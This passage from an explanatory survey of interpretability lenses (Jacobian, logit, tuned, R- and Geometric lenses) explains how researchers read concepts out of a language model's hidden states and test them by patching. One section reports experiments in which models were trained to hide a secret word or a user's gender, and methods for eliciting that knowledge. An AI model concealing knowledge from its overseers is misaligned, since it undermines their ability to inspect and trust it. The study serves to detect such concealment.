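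Later positions matter because a model often retrieves information before using it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic invited, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At *Jordan*, a model already retrieves facts such as *basketball* and *Chicago*, although neither is a likely next token. A lens that considers only the next token is unlikely to rank *basketball* highly there. The J-lens does, because strengthening that concept at *Jordan* makes the word more likely a few tokens later. The review also points out that, in Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens.

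#### What does the average leave out?

An average of many matrices need not resemble any of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a small change in a given direction, the size of the averaged effect is a product of three factors:

size of averaged effect = average size × consistency across positions × consistency across contexts

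Each consistency factor lies between 0 and 1. If strengthening a direction raises the logit of *basketball* in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average is zero, however strong the individual effects are. The formula suggests that the J-lens should favour slowly changing information, such as a document's topic, over syntax, which changes from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences in which they could adjust each factor, and the lens ranked the hidden variables in the predicted order in almost every run. They have not tested the theory in the same way on full-size language models.

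Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens as correlational and the J-lens as causal. The reviewer explains the difference with another version of the basketball example. A regression from middle states to final states picks up whatever tends to accompany *basketball* by the end of the network, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian measures the effect of strengthening the concept by an amount too small to trigger all that later processing.

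However, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) points out that if the hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would exactly equal the slope of the best linear fit. Ostrow and colleagues note that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. So the contrast between causal and correlational is real, but it depends partly on the distribution of hidden states. Whatever the distribution, the two lenses also differ because the J-lens has no constant term, covers later positions, and is not trained to match the output.

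### How do the three lenses compare?

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. To answer or continue each prompt, the model should need a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets cover two-step questions, prompts in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, passages that evoke an unnamed idea, misspelled words and rhyming couplets.

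Blank and colleagues (2026) later wrote similar prompts for *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. Completing "The color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" with *red* requires the intermediate step *Mars*. A passage about a woman whom strangers photograph in the grocery store should evoke *fame*. The misspelling *resturant* should lead to *restaurant*, and a first line of verse that ends in *fog* might lead the model to plan *dog* as a rhyme.

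#### Finding the unstated concept

For each prompt, Gurnee and colleagues chose one position in advance and checked whether the expected concept was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. They repeated this for different values of k and combined the results into one score. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and evoked ideas but large on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and found almost none of the expected concepts for evoked ideas or couplets.

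The readings for the question about Mars show why. From the lower layers to the upper ones, the J-lens gave *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*. The logit lens also gave *Mars* and *red* in the upper layers, but below depth 58, on a scale from 0 at the bottom of the network to 100 at the top, it gave fragments such as *vah* and *valea*. The tuned lens gave *red* from depth 38 onward.

This pattern was fairly typical of Claude Sonnet 4.5:

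| Depth | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | mostly noise | mostly noise | mainly the effect of its constant term |
| 38–58 | starts to show unstated concepts | mostly noise | likely outputs |
| 62–92 | unstated concepts | starts to show the same concepts | likely outputs |
| last few layers | next token | next token | next token |

The score gives full credit for a concept that appears at only one layer, so it is a poor measure of how early each lens finds the concept. The reviewer thinks it therefore understates the J-lens's practical advantage, since the logit lens often catches up in later layers. However, the prompts test for what the J-lens's designers built it to find, and they include only single-token concepts. Gurnee et al. and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) both extend the method to phrases.

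#### Changing the concept inside the model

A concept's appearance in a reading doesn't prove that the model uses it, so the researchers changed the hidden states and measured the effect on the output. At each layer, a lens assigns every token a direction in the hidden state that raises that token's score. In the first test, they removed the state's component along the direction for the unstated concept. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

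In the second test, they swapped two concepts. They measured how much of the state lay along each concept's vector, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the state alone. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, it answered *Soccer*, but after a swap between *Soccer* and *Rugby*, it answered *Rugby*. To compare the lenses, they swapped an unstated concept for another and checked whether the top answer changed to the one the new concept implied. J-lens swaps succeeded substantially more often than swaps with the other lenses in models of three sizes.

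A fair objection to the first test is that J-lens vectors come from effects on the output, so they are bound to affect it. The objection also applies to swaps such as *Soccer* for *Rugby*, where the model outputs the swapped concept itself, but it is much weaker for two-step questions. The J-lens vector for *Mars* comes from the average effect on the word *Mars*, but we test the model's answer about colour. If changing the planet changes the colour accordingly, the later layers must be using the planet to find the colour.

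#### Predicting the next token

The order reverses when the lenses are ranked by how closely they match the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens matched it best at every depth. The J-lens matched it worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network.

The tuned lens scores best on this measure because it is trained on it, and the same training explains why it scores worse on the others. Suppose the model will end with *red* at 0.9 and *Mars* at 0.01, with the remaining 0.09 on other tokens. A lens that gives *Mars* 0.9 and *red* 0.05 at a middle layer may be right about what the layer contains, but its KL divergence from the final output is about 2.6 nats. Training reduces this divergence by making the map replace *Mars* with *red* at the earliest layer it can. Likely outputs therefore tend to displace *Mars* from the list, though not always.

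According to Gurnee and colleagues, the tuned lens often does this by detecting what kind of token is coming and then outputting the most likely token of that kind. An early *red* may therefore mean only that the lens has detected a question about colour. It doesn't show that the model has already identified the planet or its colour.

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage comes almost entirely from its constant term. Its matrix hardly changes the vectors that the logit lens uses, and without the constant, the two lenses give nearly the same readings. In the three-token model, suppose A is the identity and b is (5, −1). The state (1, 1) becomes (6, 0), and the tuned lens gives *Paris* a probability of 0.77. The state (1, 2) becomes (6, 1), and the tuned lens still gives *Paris* 0.71, although the logit lens would favour *Rome* at 0.55. A large constant improves predictions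 on average by favouring common tokens, but it leaves the prompt with almost no effect on the reading. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens ignores its input at these depths.

That can't be true of every model. In the 32-billion-parameter models that Lombardo and colleagues tested, a fitted lens could predict the model's final choice from the first layer at about 20% of positions. No token is common enough for a fixed guess to be right that often, so the lens must be using the state. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that information about the prediction is present from the start but that the logit lens can't read it. Much of this information may come from common word pairs such as *Barack Obama*.

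### Does the advantage hold in other models?

One small replication on GPT-2 found no advantage for the J-lens. The J-lens ranked the model's top next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of the small model, the J-lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's was between 1 and 43. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference.

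This test gives a fair reason not to use the J-lens to predict the next token, but it doesn't contradict the results from Claude. It mainly measured next-token agreement, on which the J-lens also came last in Anthropic's own comparison, and it didn't look for unstated concepts. The J-lens also lost on tokens up to five positions ahead, where it might have been expected to do better, but most tokens in ordinary text aren't concepts that a model retrieves and holds for later use. The models tested were also tiny by current standards, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, and may do little of the multi-step processing that the six prompt sets are meant to reveal.

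The replication also exposed a weakness in rank-based measures. After its author set all but the largest 1% of the J-lens matrix's entries to zero, the lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers. But its top-ranked token on the 60 test prompts was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often right, so a lens that favors them can score well without extracting anything from the prompt.

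The reviewer and two colleagues got more favourable results on a larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, where they reproduced several of Anthropic's experiments with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. The reviewer still expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

### Are the early layers really empty?

All three lenses give poor readings in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. These layers may contain no concepts that the model could put into words, or the lenses may fail to find them. Blank and colleagues tested the second possibility with the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens.

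Software computes a Jacobian by working backwards through the network and combining the derivatives of each step. The R-lens replaces some of these derivatives with other quantities but uses the same hidden states and unembedding matrix. One of its rules applies to normalisation, which discards a vector's length. The ordinary derivative along the vector is therefore zero, even though the vector's direction determines the output. The R-lens treats the number that normalisation divides by as fixed, so this derivative is no longer zero. Other rules make similar changes to the feedforward steps. Together, the rules are meant to stop errors from building up over many layers.

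In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens ranked *Japan* highly at the word *sushi* from layer 2, while the J-lens did so only from layer 14. In the basketball example, *basketball* appeared at the word *Jordan* at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the J-lens. The R-lens was no better than the J-lens on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

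Blank and colleagues also removed the directions for unstated concepts on 30 two-step questions. In nearly all the models, removing R-lens directions lowered accuracy much more than removing J-lens or logit-lens directions. The R-lens gives up the exact derivative, and with it the J-lens's clear mathematical definition, so the case for it depends on such tests. They suggest that early J-lens readings are empty at least partly because of the lens.

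### What would count as a correct reading?

When two lenses disagree about a hidden state, the state alone doesn't determine which is right. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a definition that would settle such disagreements. They run the state at a middle layer through the rest of the network, but restrict every attention head to the current position so that no more information can arrive from other tokens. They define the correct reading as the top token the network then outputs. This method, which they call the Geometric Lens, needs no fitting.

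With the other positions cut off, the remaining layers are a fixed function that maps each hidden state to one token. The function therefore divides the space of hidden states into regions, each labeled with a token, and the reading is the label of the region that contains the state.

For the prompt "The capital of France is", the Geometric Lens's top token at around layers 20 to 25 of Microsoft's Phi-2 is *Paris* without a leading space. In later layers, it is *Paris* with the space, which fits the sentence. The logit lens shows no such switch. Ma and Wolfinger conclude that the model first finds the fact and then the right form of the word.

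Ma and Wolfinger also gave models a misleading premise, for example that Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, and then asked which city the Louvre is in. The models usually answered with one of the two irrelevant cities. The researchers then took the lens's top token at layer 20 as the answer instead of the model's output. For questions about Berlin, the Geometric Lens recovered the correct city in 49% of cases in Phi-2 and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0% and 1% for the logit lens. Results varied widely, and the Geometric Lens's rate for London in Gemma-2-9B was only 6%. They did not test the tuned lens or the J-lens.

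The definition precisely specifies what the model would output from a state without information from other positions. In the real model, later layers do use other positions, so they may behave oddly without them. The Geometric Lens could also show an answer before the model has computed it. If a state contains both *Mars* and the request for a colour, the remaining layers may be able to produce *red* from that state alone. The lens would then show *red*, even though the model has so far identified only the planet.

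The tuned lens counts as correct if it matches the final output, and the Geometric Lens if it matches what the remaining layers would produce alone. Neither standard is enough to show that a layer contains an unstated concept that the model uses. A better test is to replace the concept and see whether the answer changes as it should, but this requires knowing in advance which concept to look for.

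It also helps if a method that doesn't depend on the lens gives the same result. The reviewer found one such case convincing, in multi-step arithmetic. J-lens directions for the intermediate results worked in successive bands of layers, in the order of the calculation. Gurnee and colleagues also obtained directions without the lens, by averaging differences between hidden states, and these worked in the same bands.

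## What have layer-by-layer readings shown about how a prediction forms?

Applying a lens at every layer gives a series of distributions for a single prediction, which researchers have used to describe how the prediction forms. These readings are only observations, so to learn whether the model relies on what a lens shows, researchers have to change the hidden states. They usually do this by activation patching, in which they copy a hidden state from one run into the same layer of another and measure how the output changes.

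### Do early layers guess common words?

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, gave four models the openings of Wikipedia paragraphs and recorded the tuned lens's top token after every layer. The models were the largest GPT-2, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Rarer tokens ranked first more often in later layers. By the last layer, other tokens had replaced about 80% of the common early tokens and nearly all of the rare ones.

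Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". Early layers have gathered little context, so a common word is the best available bet.

With the logit lens, by contrast, most of the top tokens at early layers are outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens failing at that depth, since nearly the whole vocabulary is outside the top thousand and a meaningless reading will usually produce one of those tokens.

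The finding therefore depends on the tuned lens, whose training might favour common tokens. Gupta and colleagues ran two checks. In one, they compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average in Pythia's final output, and the two matched even in early layers. But training would produce that match even if a layer contained nothing useful. Without any information about the text, the best a lens can do is output the same distribution every time. The fixed distribution with the lowest average KL divergence from the model's outputs is their average, and its top token will be a common one.

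For the second check, they retrained the lens after cutting the weight of *the* in the training loss by a factor of 1,000. *The* had been the second most frequent top token in Pythia's early layers, and it stayed second. This is better evidence, because a lens that only reproduced the average should have almost stopped showing *the*. But they changed only one token, and a lens that raises other common words may also raise *the*.

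About a fifth of the common early tokens remain at the output, so the early readings probably reflect something in the text, as they did in the models Lombardo and colleagues tested. No intervention tested whether later layers use these early candidates. The early states probably support little more than a guess, and the readings don't show that the network makes one.

### Answer options and multi-token facts

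Gupta and colleagues found a clearer pattern in tasks with a fixed set of answers. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with answers A to D, sentences that the model had to label *positive* or *negative*, and two similar tasks. In roughly the first half of the network, the permitted answers rose to the top ranks together, and the second half mostly reordered them. On MMLU, Pythia's top-ranked letter kept changing, while on the sentiment task *positive* stayed ahead of *negative*, on average, until the last layer.

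Here they intervened by copying the hidden state from which the model was about to answer a sentiment question into a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered *positive* or *negative* when they patched a late one. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed all the permitted answers at the top. In the fourth, Llama 3 8B, the lens put the switch too late, partly because *neutral*, which was not a permitted answer, ranked among the top two.

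The patching experiment doesn't use the lens, so it is good evidence that the state commits to a type of answer around the middle of the network. It is weaker evidence about what happens before and after. An early patch may fail because later layers can read the MMLU question again from other positions. The experiment also doesn't test whether the second half of the network compares the options.

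Gupta and colleagues tested factual recall with prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", which the model should continue with *New York City*. They recorded the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked each token of a correct answer top. In Pythia, which has 32 layers, single-token answers reached the top rank at about layer 15. In three-token answers, the first token reached it at about layer 27 on average, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12.

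The later tokens have an advantage because the text already contains *New York* by the time the model predicts *City*. It is less clear why the first token of a long answer needs more layers than a single-token answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of the name. But the two groups contain different facts, and a tokenizer gives single tokens to common names, which may be easier to recall. When the models answered with a wrong fact, the later tokens still tended to appear sooner than the first, but long answers no longer took more layers than short ones, so length alone can't explain the difference.

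They also report early-exit experiments, which count how often a layer's top token already matches the final prediction. These experiments use the same tuned-lens readings, so they are not independent evidence.

Frequency also complicates their comparison of parts of speech. Determiners such as *the* first reached the top rank at about layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. A lens that showed *the* at every position in the early layers would produce the same difference, because it would match the model's final prediction whenever that prediction was *the*.

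### When does the top token settle?

A token can lead briefly in an early layer and lose its place. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, uses a stricter measure, the settling layer:

settling layer = the lowest layer from which every reading has the same top token as the final output

If *Rome* is the top prediction at layers 5 and 6, and again from layer 20 to layer 32, it first appears at layer 5 but its settling layer is 20.

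Hu applied the logit lens to six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters as they continued nine prompts. In five of the six, more than half of the tokens settled in the top quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, where the median token settled 87% of the way up. Tokens also settled late in Oskin's much smaller models.

The entropy of the readings rose at first, then fell in the middle layers, before the top token had settled. The distribution therefore narrows to a few candidates before the top one is final. Gupta and colleagues found the same order in questions with fixed answers, using a different lens.

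Of the six models, only Llama 3.1 8B had no training after pretraining, and Hu notes that its tokens settled earliest. Repetitive output may be part of the reason. In one run of 2,048 tokens, the model fell into a loop and used only 45 different tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the prediction may settle early regardless of how the model was trained.

### What happens to a forbidden word?

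Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often fails when told to answer a question without using the most natural word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tracks the forbidden word's lens probability through all 28 of the model's layers, on 2,500 questions with one-word answers. For each question, the study sampled 16 answers without any restriction and 16 with an instruction not to use the word. With the instruction, the model still used the word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was at least 0.8.

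With or without the instruction, the word's lens probability stayed near zero up to layer 21 (counting from 0) and then rose. Among the questions with the strongest pull toward the word, its final probability without the instruction was about the same whether the model later obeyed (0.93) or not (0.94). Adding the instruction lowered it to 0.22 when the model obeyed, but only to 0.86 when it didn't. When the model obeyed, the word's probability climbed until about layer 25 and then fell, whereas in the failures it kept rising.

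This gap arises partly because the study counts a case as a failure when the model's most probable answer contains the word. The shape of the curves is more informative, because it shows that even when the model obeys, the word becomes readable before the last few layers remove it.

The patching results support this. For 250 of the questions, the experiment copied the state at the answer position from the run without the instruction into the run with it. If the suppression had already happened by the patched layer, the patch should undo it. When the model had followed the instruction, patching any layer up to 25 raised the word's probability by at most 0.07, so the last two layers still suppressed the word, presumably by drawing on the instruction at earlier positions. Patching layer 26 raised it by 0.24. Patching layer 27, the last, raised it by 0.38, but this is weak evidence because it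 restores the output of the run without the instruction.

In the failures, by contrast, patching layers 20 to 23 lowered the word's probability by 0.05 to 0.14. The states in the run with the instruction were therefore already making the word more likely, even though the logit lens gave it almost no probability at layers 20 and 21. Naming the word seems to have cued the model to produce it. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes.

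### Why can a token be readable but unused, or used but unreadable?

The lens measures how well a state matches the rows of the unembedding matrix. But later layers apply their own weights to the state, and those weights may respond to different directions.

We can see this by adding a third number to each state in the three-token model. The unembedding matrix ignores it, so the rows for *Paris*, *Rome* and *city* become (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Take two prompts whose states after the second layer are (3, 1, 1) and (3, 1, −1). The lens gives *Paris* 0.68 for both. Now suppose the last layer adds (3, −1, 0) if the third number is positive and (−3, 5, 0) if it is negative:

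| State after layer 2 | Lens reading | Final state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1) | *Paris* 0.68 | (6, 0, 1) | *Paris* 0.82 |
| (3, 1, −1) | *Paris* 0.68 | (0, 6, −1) | *Rome* 0.82 |

For the second prompt, the unreadable third number determined the answer, and *Paris*, though readable, had no influence on it. Lincroft and colleagues warn that both can happen in real models, where later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a top token.

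The example also shows that a token can become readable at a different layer from the one that determines the model's output. With the logit lens, *Rome* becomes readable only at the last layer, but the third number had already fixed the outcome, and an earlier layer must have written that number. In some cases, the forbidden word was readable at layer 25, but the model went on to avoid it. The layer at which a token becomes readable also depends on the lens. A tuned lens can learn to translate a sign such as the third number into the answer it will lead to, so it would show *Rome* one layer sooner without any change in the model.

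### Does the model know the right count?

Datta and colleagues may have found a large-scale case of information that is readable inside a model but goes unused. They asked open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score about 33%, and the models scored close to that.

Yet the hidden states contained enough information to do much better. Datta and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the count from a single state. At the word's last token, the probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers, including on words they had not seen in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy dropped below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

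To find where the answer went wrong, they used the logit lens to track a probability gap:

gap = probability of the model's eventual answer − probability of the correct answer

When a model answered wrongly, the gap widened mainly in the last layers. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answers 1, and its final layer raised the probability of the answer it gave by about 30 percentage points. In Llama 3.2 3B, whose answers are close to random, the rise was about 7 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that the late layers suppress a correct answer the model has already computed.

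The readings don't quite show that, because the gap between the wrong and right answers can widen when the right answer loses probability or when only the wrong one gains it. The readings also cover only cases where the model answered wrongly, so the gap had to end above zero. A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples how to extract a count, so its success shows that the state contains the necessary spelling information, but not that the model has turned it into a count.

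Patching gave the suppression account only weak support. One attention head in Qwen's last layer made the correct answer less likely when its output was patched in from a prompt with that answer. No head consistently carried information about the letters to the end of the prompt. It therefore remains possible that these models give a default answer because the count never reaches the position where it is needed.

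### Can the lens recover a word that the model is hiding?

Researchers can judge a lens more easily when they know in advance what the model is hiding. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game in which each version gave hints about its own secret word without writing it. The secret word did not appear in the training data, so the model had to infer it from examples of hints.

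The researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32, averaged each token's probability over the model's response, and discarded tokens that the response already contained. Over ten prompts per model, the secret word was the top token at least once for 35% of the models and among the top five at least once for 75%. They did better with a simpler method, which was to show the hints to another language model. It guessed the word at least once for 95% of the models. Starting the model's answer for it, with a phrase such as "My secret word is", worked for 70% of the models after a few rounds of the game, while asking directly never worked.

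A larger study followed in October, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. It used three secret words and measured how much each method helped a small language model guess the word. The guesser always saw the conversation, and in the lens condition it also saw the top 100 tokens at layer 32. The study tested prompts that asked for a hint and prompts that demanded the word outright:

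| What the guesser received | Correct after a request for a hint | Correct after a demand for the word |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 42.1% | 1.1% |
| Plus logit-lens tokens | 84.0% | 4.1% |
| Plus tokens whose embeddings were most similar to the hidden state | 85.1% | 2.8% |
| Plus an answer that the researchers had started for the model | not tested | 4.3% |
| Plus a user's message that the researchers had started and the model completed | not tested | 7.2% |

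When the model gave hints, the lens doubled the success rate. Tokens from the original Gemma 2, which had no secret, lowered the success rate to 19.4%, so the improvement came from information about the secret rather than from having a list of candidates. But comparing the state directly with the token embeddings, without the final normalisation or the unembedding matrix, worked just as well.

When the prompt demanded the secret word, almost nothing helped recover it. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse such a demand without using the secret, so the word may be missing from the hidden states. A model can therefore have learned a fact that no lens could find in a particular conversation.

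They also trained models to conceal what they had learned about the user's gender. When asked directly, these models revealed almost nothing, and the guesser was right 50% of the time from the conversation alone. Lens tokens raised its accuracy to 66%, and writing the start of the model's answer raised it to 95%. For a third kind of secret, an encoded instruction in the prompt, starting the answer again worked far better than the lens.

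An earlier draft of the October study reported better results for methods that read hidden states. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the models in that draft almost entirely on material about the secret, which left unusually strong traces of it throughout the network. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Results from narrowly trained models may therefore exaggerate how well a lens would work on other models.

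### Which layers best predict human reading?

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) treat each layer's reading as a prediction and compare it with data from human readers. People tend to slow down at unexpected words. Psycholinguists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log p, where p is the word's predicted probability, usually taken from a language model's final output. Kuribayashi and colleagues used the logit lens to calculate surprisal at every layer of 21 models, from 14 million to 66 billion parameters, and also used the tuned lens for 14 of them. When a word had several tokens, they added up the tokens' surprisals.

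They then tested how much a word's surprisal improved a statistical prediction of reading behaviour that already included its length, its frequency and the same facts about the two preceding words. Self-paced reading records how quickly people press a button to see the next word, and gaze duration records how long their eyes rest on a word. In the maze task, readers choose which of two words can continue the sentence. The N400 is an electrical response in the brain that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Here are the improvements in fit for the first and last fifths of the layers, averaged over models (higher is better):

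| Measure and texts | Logit lens, first fifth | Logit lens, last fifth | Tuned lens, first fifth | Tuned lens, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 23.6 | 7.1 | 16.9 | 6.3 |
| Gaze duration, Dundee corpus | 16.5 | 10.4 | 17.1 | 10.5 |
| Maze task, Natural Stories | 1.6 | 31.8 | 9.7 | 39.6 |
| N400, Federmeier et al. (2007) | 0.9 | 27.7 | 1.5 | 28.7 |
| N400, UCL corpus | 57.5 | 32.3 | 11.3 | 37.1 |

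Early layers generally fit the fast measures better, while late layers fit the slower ones better. The two lenses mostly give the same result, except on the N400 data from the UCL corpus, which early layers fit better under the logit lens and late layers fit better under the tuned lens. The pattern also has exceptions in other texts. For example, in one set of sentences, the last layers fit gaze durations best under both lenses.

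Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers match quick reading because they use little context. In the tuned-lens readings, surprisal from early layers was closest to that of a model that predicts from only the preceding word. Surprisal from later layers came closer to that of OPT-66B, the most accurate model they tested. If the early readings reflect word pairs, they depend on more than each word's overall frequency, which suggests that Gupta and colleagues' early guesses also depend partly on the text.

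Earlier studies had found that larger models predicted reading times worse than smaller ones, but those studies used only the final layer. With the best layer from each model, larger models usually did as well as smaller ones or better. This comparison favors deeper models, which have more layers to choose from. But in many of the larger models, most of the inner layers beat the best final-layer score in their family, so the result doesn't depend on a single layer that happened to score well.

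All of this evidence is correlational. Kuribayashi and colleagues did not alter any hidden states, and a matching pattern of surprisal doesn't show that people and models process sentences in the same stages. It matters less here, though, whether later layers use what the lens shows, because a lens reading can predict how long a person looks at a word even if the model never uses it.

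## How can a layer give a probability to a phrase of several tokens?

A logit-lens reading covers only the next token. If a prompt ends with "Not even light can escape from a", the reading at the last position gives a probability for *black* but doesn't show whether *hole* or *coffee* would follow. If we use that reading to score phrases, *black hole* and *black coffee* get the same score at every layer.

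Researchers can avoid the problem by testing only single-token words, but in some languages that leaves very few. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens to study which language Meta's Llama-2 models favour in their middle layers. Only 15 of the 115 Russian words in one of their tests are single tokens for Llama-2, and only one of their 99 Estonian words is.

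### Scoring the start of the phrase

One workaround is to score the first token and ignore the rest. *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the study of forbidden words, does this whenever a word has several tokens. This works well if the first token nearly determines the rest of the phrase, as *black* may do for *black hole* in a text about astronomy.

Other first tokens are much less informative. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses three bytes for most Chinese characters, and a tokenizer that has no token for a character uses its bytes as tokens instead. *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the correct answer is 准备 ("preparation"). The first byte of 准 is 0xE5, which also begins the other characters in a block of 4,096, so we can infer little about the word from a high probability for that byte.

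A word can also begin with several different tokens. Wendler and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all of them:

start score = Σ p_ℓ(t), over every token t that could begin the word

For *flower*, the sum includes *f*, *fl*, *flow* and *flower*, each with and without a leading space. For the Chinese word 花, it includes the token for the whole character and the token for its first byte. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, use the same sum. To get a distribution over languages, they divide each language's score by the total for all the candidate languages.

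The start score includes probability that a single first token would miss, but it also includes more false matches, since *f* begins *fish* and *fresh* as well. Words in two languages can share a starting token, as *photograph* and the French *photographier* share *photo*. Wendler and colleagues discarded such pairs, but Bayazit and colleagues did not remove words for this reason alone.

The start score is best treated as an upper limit on the word's probability. The model can't write the word without first writing one of these tokens, so the word can't be more probable than the sum of their probabilities, though it can be far less probable. *Black hole* and *black coffee* still get the same score because they have the same starting tokens.

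### Scoring every token

Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, needed to tell Japanese words from Chinese ones. They used two-character words because the languages share many characters and a single character often has no clear meaning. Even two-character words can share their first character. *Music* is 音楽 in Japanese and 音乐 in Chinese, so if a tokenizer splits both words after 音, the first token can't show which language the model is using.

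Their method scores a phrase one token at a time, at a chosen layer ℓ:

1. Run the model on the prompt, apply the logit lens to the layer-ℓ state at the last position, and record the probability of the phrase's first token.
2. Append that token to the input, even if it ranked low. Run the model again and record the second token's probability at layer ℓ, now reading from the new last position.
3. Continue to the end of the phrase, then multiply the probabilities.

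If q is the prompt and the phrase w consists of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the result is:

p_ℓ(w | q) = ∏ᵢ p_ℓ(xᵢ | q, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to n

This is the chain rule, applied to a middle layer instead of the last one. Each factor comes from the position just before the token it scores. If the prompt has m tokens, xᵢ is at position m + i, and we read its probability at position m + i − 1:

p_ℓ(xᵢ | q, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) = the entry for xᵢ in softmax(W_U norm(h(ℓ, m + i − 1)))

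An easy mistake is to read the probability of xᵢ at its own position, which would give the probability that the next token is xᵢ again. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) uses the method to score the full text of multiple-choice answers. Its printed formula takes every factor from the same position, which is probably a misprint, because the paper's description includes the earlier tokens in the input.

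#### A worked example

Here are made-up readings for a three-layer model and the prompt "Not even light can escape from a":

| Layer | *black* | *hole* after *black* | *coffee* after *black* | *black hole* | *black coffee* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.0005 |

At layer 2, *black hole* scores 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. In log probabilities, that is −1.20 − 0.51 = −1.71 nats. *Black coffee* scores a twelfth as much, although its first token has the same score of 0.30.

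At layer 3, the probability of the first token alone (0.50) is close to that of *black hole* (0.49). At layer 1, it is five times the phrase's probability. First-token scoring can therefore seem accurate at the output and still be wrong in earlier layers.

### One pass for every layer

The method as described needs a separate run for each token, but one run is enough. Because attention is causal, the hidden states at *black* are the same whether or not *hole* comes after it. We can therefore give the model the prompt and the whole phrase at once, and each position will have the same hidden states as in a separate run.

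This is called teacher forcing, because the input contains the chosen phrase rather than tokens that the model picked. The run goes through the whole network, so it provides the readings for every layer as well as every token. For a five-token phrase in a 32-layer model, there are 160 of them:

```
tokens = prompt_tokens + phrase_tokens
m = length(prompt_tokens)
n = length(phrase_tokens)
h = run_model(tokens)        # h[layer, position], counted from 1

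for layer = 1 to L:
    score[layer] = 0
    for i = 1 to n:
        logits = W_U · norm(h[layer, m + i - 1])
        score[layer] += log_softmax(logits)[phrase_tokens[i]]
```

The phrase probability at a layer is e raised to that layer's score. The code adds log probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities because long products soon become tiny. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) calculates the probability of 50-token passages in the same way, but only at the final layer. As the paper points out, if each token has a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of only about 0.5%.

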